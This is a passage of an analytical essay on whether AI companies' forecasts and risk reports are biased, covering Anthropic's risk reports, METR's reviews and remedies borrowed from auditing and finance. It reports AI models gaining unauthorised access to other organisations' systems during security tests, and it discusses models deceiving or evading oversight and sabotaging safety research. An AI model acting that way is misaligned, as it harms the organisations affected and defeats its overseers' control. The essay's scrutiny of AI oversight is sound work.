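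The good results also come from a single period of fast growth. Mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all rose together between 2025 and 2026, so they are not independent tests of forecasting skill. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will do well in such a period, whatever their reasoning. Carmakers had the same habit between 2016 and 2022, and their forecasts turned out badly. Todd's ranking of company leaders above superforecasters could therefore reverse if progress slowed.

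Company leaders have information that outsiders lack. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, registered her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024, when the best FrontierMath score was about 2%. A week later OpenAI announced a model that scored about 24%, a result that people at the company must have known before she did. Members of the expert panel who thought AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize Problem often cited a statement by Hassabis about one of the problems. Those who thought it unlikely tended to ignore the statement or dismiss it as corporate talk, and they were wrong. Discounting a forecast because of who made it can be a mistake when that person has seen the evidence.

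AI companies can also help make their predictions come true. They decide what to train their models for, and Epoch AI, a research group, notes that some AI company staff have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified. A bold prediction can also attract money for the computing power needed to fulfil it, just as Gartner's attention could help a software supplier win customers. A forecast that comes true this way is still accurate, and the public would be unwise to ignore it. But it shows less foresight than it appears to, and forecasts that depend on such funding may fail if investors stop providing it.

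### Test scores, revenue and work

Test scores are easier to forecast than AI's effects on the economy. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's review describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
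|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

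The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that about two-thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI had announced its jump to 24% on FrontierMath, which makes the FrontierMath forecast less impressive. Even so, the forecasts of test scores were mostly close, while the revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure.

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's sales from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI notes that many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Cotra's revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was also far too low, although most of her forecasts of test scores were slightly too high. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach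 a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had already passed $100 billion by July.

So even enthusiasts with no company to promote gave too little weight to sales news that was good for investors. But high sales don't prove that customers are benefiting. Stringham, who advises mid-sized companies on using AI, says too many of them set their AI budgets out of fear of falling behind. If the benefits don't follow, those companies could cut their spending, and investors would face the bad outcome after several years of record revenue.

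The evidence on productivity is much weaker than the evidence on sales. METR found that AI made software developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, they said on average that AI made them four times as fast. Both figures could be right, since the groups and tools differ, but Lifland and colleagues think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the effect. Kokotajlo estimates a twofold speedup.

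Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd notes that most of them predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. The median expert on the 2025 panel expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%.

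Some company leaders expect much larger effects on jobs. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, that is, by 2030. Amodei profits from AI and still predicted a bad outcome, but it is bad news only for workers. For employers and investors, the prediction is also a claim about how much paid work Anthropic's products could replace, so it may be only weak evidence against the idea that commercial forecasters avoid bad news.

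## What AI companies say about the risks of their own models

If Amodei is right that AI will eliminate office jobs, most of the people who lose those jobs will work outside Anthropic. A forecast that Anthropic's own models might cause a catastrophe could seriously hurt the company itself, because it might bring regulation, frighten customers and delay products. Anthropic and other frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, still publish assessments of whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic calls its assessments risk reports and expects to issue one every three to six months.

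### What a risk report contains

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 covers four threats. A model might sabotage the organisation that uses it, for example by corrupting safety research. It might automate research so quickly that the balance of power between countries shifts or people lose control of the technology. It might help a small group make a known chemical or biological weapon, or help a better-funded group make a new one.

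For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm could come about, what its models can do, how they behave and what safeguards it has. It then rates the overall risk in words. Its February ratings were "very low" for automated research, "very low but not negligible" for both sabotage and known weapons, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new weapons.

Anthropic discusses both how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk can be tiny even if the total is large. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make little difference.

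In August, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment in more detail. Roughly, it counts a model's internal processing as misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. According to a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic divides the risk into several types of misalignment and treats each as a product:

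expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic describes these factors in words too. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects most of what they do, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would limit the catastrophic harm if they did. One reader might take those phrases to mean 0.1% and 70%, which gives a 0.03% chance that the models are misaligned and safeguards don't limit the harm. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which gives 2.25%. The second figure is 75 times the first, and neither accounts for how much harm such models would do.

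The steps in the argument also depend on each other. Anthropic's first claim is that its models probably can't deceive or evade the people and systems that oversee them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. This makes the argument less reassuring than it looks, just as a pool of home loans is riskier when one slump can cause many defaults.

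### Why nobody can score the word "low"

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's risk scale has no strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium". The UN's climate panel defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz would have chosen "medium". They may disagree about the danger or only about what the words mean.

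If "low" means a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe every six months, the risk over ten years is about 0.2%, but if it means 1 in 200, the ten-year risk is nearly 10%. Most people would not object to the first risk but would not knowingly accept the second.

These forecasts would be clearer with numbers, but they would still be hard to check. Suppose a company put the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 for each half-year and the true figure was 1 in 20. There would still be a 36% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the company would appear to have been right. If the catastrophe did happen and it was human extinction, nobody would be alive to correct the forecast. The models also change between reports, so ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't be 20 tests of the same thing.

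Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, similarly writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

Smaller incidents provide a partial track record, as near misses do in aviation. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems three times during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic looked for such cases only after incidents at OpenAI.

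Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, of roughly 141,000 records, had missed a fourth case. Staff found it in August because they were assembling records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also raised its February risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering that one of its safeguards had had a gap for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a company's ratings are unbiased, later corrections should lower them about as often as they raise them. One correction can't show a pattern, but outsiders could keep a record of such corrections. That record would include only errors that the company finds and admits.

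### What METR concluded

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In October 2026, three of its staff examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its efforts to train models to behave well.

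That reason will not hold for long. A model that is safe because it is too weak will not stay safe as it becomes more capable, though one that is safe because it shares its developers' aims might. Anthropic is also finding capability harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

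Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, a rating of "low" is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is substantial. If the company's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is substantial, that rating should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 8.6%.

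Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. The omitted examples led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies have good reasons to keep some security details private, but this omission also made Anthropic look better.

METR and Anthropic have judged at least three of the same questions this year:

| Anthropic's assessment | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
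|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | Agreed, but because of evidence from outside the report |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Low | Agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

In its February review, METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about what the model could do. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were badly framed, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do the research in question, and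 because nobody had publicly reported the model doing it.

The early-warning threshold in the third row is the point at which AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it by mid-July, though Anthropic thought they had not.

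In all three cases, METR accepted the rating but was less sure of it than Anthropic was. Anthropic's ratings thus resemble a forecast whose central estimate is about right but whose range is too narrow. For rare disasters, the range matters most, because nearly all the danger comes from the chance that the central estimate is badly wrong.

However, these reviews are not a proper test of bias, which would require the developer and the outsider to each write down a probability for the same precisely defined event before seeing the other's answer. METR's reviewers read Anthropic's answer first, which may have influenced their own, and much of their evidence came from Anthropic. The reviews also cover only one developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* improves on this last point by examining the risk from AI agents inside four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI)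 over the same month. Comparing each company's own numerical estimate with METR's would show whether some developers rate themselves more leniently than others, as Plosser and Santos showed for banks that shared a loan.

METR also depends on the companies it assesses, though not for money. In its September evaluation of another Anthropic model, METR (2026) states that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers couldn't check them without that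 evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Access may also influence METR much as payment would, as it does stock analysts who need to stay on good terms with managers. But METR called the October report far from adequate, which a reviewer anxious to please would be unlikely to do.

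### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mainly published assessments of what a model can do, while Anthropic also rates the chance of disaster in its risk reports. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a model has "High" capability in an area such as biology if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" capability if it could create new ones. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and tests whether each new model is close to them.

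Capability is easier to test than risk because an outsider can give the model the same tasks the company did. But risk also depends on who uses the model and how well the safeguards work. A model can therefore have "High" capability on OpenAI's scale and pose a "low" risk on Anthropic's, so comparing the two labels doesn't show which company is more cautious.

These thresholds have sometimes led companies to err on the side of caution. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because the company couldn't rule out that the model had critical capability in cyberattacks. A delay costs the company money, so it is better evidence of sincere concern than a risk rating expressed in words.

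### Reasons to understate and to exaggerate

A developer gains from a low estimate of its own models' risk, much as a bank does, because a higher one can oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. The more a high rating would require of the developer, the stronger the temptation to avoid one. Anthropic has weakened the connection between its risk ratings and what it must do about them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. The change probably makes it easier for Anthropic to publish an honest "medium" rating, but it also means that such a rating would lead to less action.

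Calvin also cites a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the configuration error best explained the hacking incidents, and that the incidents should not be taken as a sign that its models had misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepts that the company could have handled it better. The letter plays down harm more clearly than anything in the ratings, and it was addressed to a body that could regulate the company.

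Critics also say that AI companies exaggerate the general danger of AI, both to bring in strict rules that would burden smaller rivals and to make the technology seem powerful. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals for AI legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

A company could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while understating the danger of its own products. Anthropic's strategy makes it hard to dismiss the suspicion that it does this. Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry. The case for Anthropic is therefore stronger if AI is more dangerous and Anthropic's own models are safer.

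In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed steps that he says hurt the company far more than they helped it, including supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, placing strict filters on biology questions, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. The list is still reasonable evidence against the simplest version of the charge, though Amodei chose the items himself.

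Staff have made statements that are harder to explain as marketing, because a company trying to impress regulators with its competence would not choose to make them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

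Hubinger also considers current models low-risk. He was an internal reviewer of an earlier report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. That finding is compatible with his own estimate, because the report covered models in use in 2025, while his estimate covers ten years of stronger models from every developer. But someone who reads only the report will think Hubinger expects a much milder outcome than he does.

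People with less to gain have given similar estimates. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Superforecasters are far less worried. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for specialists in such risks. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. So Hubinger's figure is high, but a stake in an AI company isn't needed to explain it. (The superforecasters' figure deserves some caution too, since they later underestimated AI progress badly.)

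### What the resignations show

Hubinger was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". He left the industry, so he wasn't promoting a rival.

According to Stanciuc, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on them, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. None of this means that Anthropic hid a forecast. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. A senior Anthropic employee could therefore state an alarming estimate openly, which is evidence against the idea that the company silences general concern about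 AI. It is weaker evidence of whether staff can challenge a particular rating before publication.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on that question, because he had led the writing of the company's safety reports. He had resigned by early October and called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson was in a position to know whether managers had softened a report, but by "broken" he could also have meant overwork, haste or ignored advice. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't address how the company edits its reports.

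In the best-documented attempt to restrain criticism, reported by Vox in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the provision, and OpenAI released former staff from it. While the agreements were in force, silence from former employees was poor evidence that they had no concerns.

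Resignations can distort a company's forecasts through self-selection, as happens among stock analysts, even if managers silence nobody. If two members of a ten-person team put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other eight put it at 5%, the team's average falls from 14% to 5% when those two resign.

Two departures from companies with thousands of employees can't show how common such views are, and people who are content with their employer's safety work rarely announce it. Comparing early drafts of a risk report with the published version would give better evidence of suppression. METR's February review offers a small example. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers can see what METR objected to before Anthropic responded.

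## Remedies that have been tested, and how they would apply to AI

In February, METR published a review both before and after the developer responded. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has tested whether it makes a developer's ratings more honest. Researchers have tested several other remedies, mostly on factories, banks and builders.

### Changing who hires and pays

The best test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The auditors measured pollution rather than forecasting it, but their incentives were much like those of a consultant whom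 a developer hires to estimate a solar farm's output. Researchers could also check the auditors' figures within days, whereas checking a forecast can take years.

Gujarat already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for filing false reports, and could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that could cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

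The researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants in the sample for a new auditing system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about 10 days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

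Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for smoke and dust, while back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be complying. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of smoke and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

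Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where it had the new incentives. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The proportion of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

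Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some of them probably work only in combination. For example, a plant can bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody checks the readings, and a lenient auditor will keep finding clients despite the checks if plants can still choose their auditors.

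The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, though something else could have changed at the same time. More scrutiny alone seems to have done little. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers, gives preliminary results for plants that government inspectors visited about four times a year instead of two. Those plants did not cut their pollution significantly.

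In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed something similar for AI. Its framework for legislation would require the largest developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, and to engage an independent evaluator who would publish a review of it. The framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for whoever will be most generous. It includes some of the Gujarat remedies, mostly as options:

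| Gujarat experiment | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | An agency could randomly assign highly rated evaluators, particularly in high-stakes cases |
| Payment from a central fund | Government money or a common industry fund |
| Back-checks of 20% of readings | No equivalent, though an agency could check that the evaluator had enough time and access |
| Bonus for accuracy | No equivalent, though an agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning |

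The lack of back-checks is the biggest gap, because without them nobody in Gujarat could have known which auditors to reward. Rating evaluators on their reasoning will favour well-argued reviews, which may still be wrong.

Random assignment also needs many evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of AI evaluators does not yet exist. If only two or three organisations can do the work, choosing among them at random will change little. Central payment would still help, and it avoids the problem with investor-paid credit ratings, where the bias may shift from favouring issuers to favouring investors.

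Companies that benefit from choosing their own assessor may resist losing that choice. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. Congress reduced the proposal to a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the board.

### Separating research from sales

In 2003 ten Wall Street banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their investment-banking business had influenced their research. The settlement barred bankers from having a say in analysts' pay, and barred analysts from helping to pitch for underwriting work. The banks also had to buy independent research for their clients for five years, but that research turned out to be of poor quality.

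In 2009, Ohad Kadan and colleagues found that, after the settlement and related rules, analysts whose employers had ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend buying its shares, but they were still reluctant to issue negative ratings. Many banks also switched from five-step to three-step rating scales around the time the rules took effect, which makes ratings from before and after hard to compare.

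In 2018 the EU's MiFID II rules began requiring fund managers to pay for research separately from trading commissions, so brokers could no longer offer it as a free extra. Bingxu Fang and colleagues found in 2020 that fewer analysts followed European companies afterwards, but that those who remained made more accurate forecasts.

The evidence on whether analysts became franker is mixed. Some research found them more willing to recommend selling, but Lang, Pinto and Sul's study of MiFID II found that recommendations became more optimistic. One possible reason is that fund managers who pay for research separately want meetings with company executives in return, and analysts need the executives' goodwill to arrange them.

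The EU has since reversed course, partly because it feared that small companies were losing coverage. Since June 2026 its rules have again let fund managers pay for research and trading together, whatever the size of the companies covered. A new EU code also bars companies that pay for research about themselves from ending the contract early because they dislike the content. The more independent American research firms already had such terms, and company-paid earnings forecasts there showed no significant bias.

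AI developers can't separate research from sales so easily. The staff who write a risk report work for the company that sells the model, and many own its shares, so moving them to another department doesn't remove their stake. In the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask developers to give risk assessors enough independence, and suitable incentives, to assess risks without bias. Signing the code is voluntary but is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI law.

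The rule against ending a research contract early would be easier to copy. A developer could promise not to withdraw an evaluator's access or block publication because of an unwelcome finding. Anthropic's June framework comes close to this. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what they want, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. Anthropic had a veto under the terms of METR's October review but chose not to use it.

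### Disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, and regulators often require it. But in an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, disclosure made advice more biased. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. Each received a suggested figure from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Advisers suggested about $16.50 on average when they earned more if the volunteers guessed accurately, and about $20 when they earned more if the volunteers guessed high. When the volunteers were also told that their advisers earned more for high guesses, the advisers suggested about $24.

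Volunteers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little. Their average guess rose from about $17 to $18, and their errors were larger. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the discount, or because they felt that someone who has been warned is responsible for the result.

The advisers had no reputation to protect and would never meet the volunteers again, so professionals might behave better. Professionals may also be able to refuse a conflict of interest. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who had that choice were more likely to refuse if they would otherwise have to disclose the conflict. Disclosure is therefore more promising for AI evaluators, who can refuse a developer's money, than for developers, who can't stop profiting from their own models.

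Most American AI law so far consists of disclosure requirements for developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York has similar publication rules, and proposes also requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

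SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This should deter developers from inventing test results, but it will do little to prevent an unjustified rating of "low", because a regulator would struggle to prove such a vague rating false.

Disclosure also lets the developer choose what to report. Anthropic's model documentation and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

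The 2025 California report on frontier AI argued for third-party assessment partly for this reason. Outsiders are more independent than a company's own staff, far more numerous, and more varied in expertise. The report also called for legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, because companies' terms of use can discourage this work. These arguments are sensible, but Gujarat's auditors were also third parties, and they filed false reports until someone changed who hired, paid and checked them.

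### Correcting a forecast for past errors

A reader who can't change the forecaster's incentives can still adjust the forecast. In reference class forecasting, a planner collects finished projects similar to the new one and works out how far each project's cost exceeded its estimate. The planner then adds enough to the new estimate to give the desired chance of staying within budget.

In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated such additions, called uplifts, for Britain's Department for Transport. Railway planners needed to add 40% to their estimates to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. For roads, the figures were 15% and 32%.

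Edinburgh's trams were an early trial of the uplift. Promoters of one proposed line expected it to cost £320 million, including an allowance for surprises. The uplift raised this to £400 million to give an 80% chance of staying within budget. The plans later changed, and the city paid £776 million for a single shortened line, against a budget of £545 million. The comparison is loose because the city built something different, but the uplift probably improved the estimate while still leaving it much too low.

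A single project can't show how accurate the method is. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with standard forecasting methods on data from real projects, and found it the most accurate for both cost and duration. The method depends on past projects resembling the new one, and deciding whether they do takes judgement.

Investors in Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel could have made the same calculation. Traffic on the toll roads in Robert Bain's sample averaged 77% of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. The tunnel's forecast was about 60,000 vehicles a day, so the central estimate would have been 46,200, with a 1-in-10 chance of fewer than about 26,000 if results follow a bell curve. Actual traffic was just under 30,000, which was a bad result but well within the range of past experience.

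Corrections stop working if forecasters anticipate them. If a bank always cuts traffic forecasts by 23%, a consultant who wants the bank to use a figure of 50,000 can submit 65,000. A test on past projects can't reveal this, because nobody inflated those forecasts to offset a correction. The bank would need to keep updating its correction as new results came in.

The difficulty in applying this to AI is choosing the reference class. Todd's rule that company leaders' six-month predictions take six to 18 months to come true is a crude correction of this kind. Correcting AI forecasts based on carmakers' promises about driverless cars would instead have made them much worse, since most people were underestimating AI. There are no past catastrophes caused by AI from which to calculate an uplift.

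### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters have a reason to state their real beliefs if their reward depends on a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives the best expected score to an honest probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance of a serious security incident this year. If it states 10%, its expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If it states 1%, its expected score is 0.098.

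The honest forecast scores only slightly better under this rule. The logarithmic score is better suited to rare events because it punishes confident mistakes more severely. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the true probability is 10%, stating 10% has an expected score of 0.33 and stating 1% has an expected score of 0.47, which is about 44% worse. Neither rule will produce honest forecasts if the developer gains more from investors or regulators by stating 1% than it loses on its score. Bank regulators made this mistake with value-at-risk breaches, for which the penalties were often smaller than the benefit of under-reporting risk.

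Large trials show that people can get better at estimating probabilities. Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events and received Brier scores. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that a short course in probability and working in teams each made forecasters more accurate. But nobody was paying these volunteers to reach a particular answer. The Gujarat bonus is better evidence that rewards for accuracy can work on people who are used to pleasing clients, although their clients had stopped paying them by then.

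The EU's code is rare in requiring AI companies to make forecasts. Developers must define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached (Samwald et al.). They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A template that METR (2025) based mainly on this code has a section for these estimates.

This is a useful start, because an outsider with access to the forecast can check it later. But the code allows developers to give a range of dates without probabilities. If a developer says "one to three years" and the model arrives after four, nobody can tell whether that was a 1-in-3 surprise or a 1-in-100 one. A forecast that gave a 10% chance of reaching the tier by June 2027 and a 50% chance by June 2028 would be much easier to score. The code also doesn't require anyone to score the forecasts. Developers send their full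 frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks.

### What Amodei's plan would change

Amodei's November proposals would add more scrutiny than any of these rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, which are also described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The other two principles concern pace. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successors, and the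 law would moderate how fast models improve across the industry.

Evaluators working inside the company would do most to reduce selective reporting, because they could see what a risk report leaves out. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, and the European AI Office has organised a workshop on the idea. These evaluators could grow too close to their colleagues, as rating analysts do with companies they cover for a long time, so rotating them would make sense. Licensing evaluators is a weaker protection, since certification did not stop Gujarat's auditors from misreporting.

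Amodei would let the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's proposal is milder because its outside evaluator could not block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The power to block a release might prevent a disaster, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to report a low risk.

One version of Anthropic's June framework would make this worse. The framework would let an agency act if either the developer or the independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. An optional safeguard against overreach would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. If legislators chose that option, a developer that honestly reported a significant risk could lose the right to release its models, but the agency could do little if the developer reported a low risk and found a lenient evaluator.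 The government testing that Amodei proposes would help only if the agency could act on the results.

Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law, so that complying with AI legislation would not protect a company that had failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. A court could make an AI company pay for a cyberattack, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence once the possible damage exceeds that amount.

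### A register of forecasts

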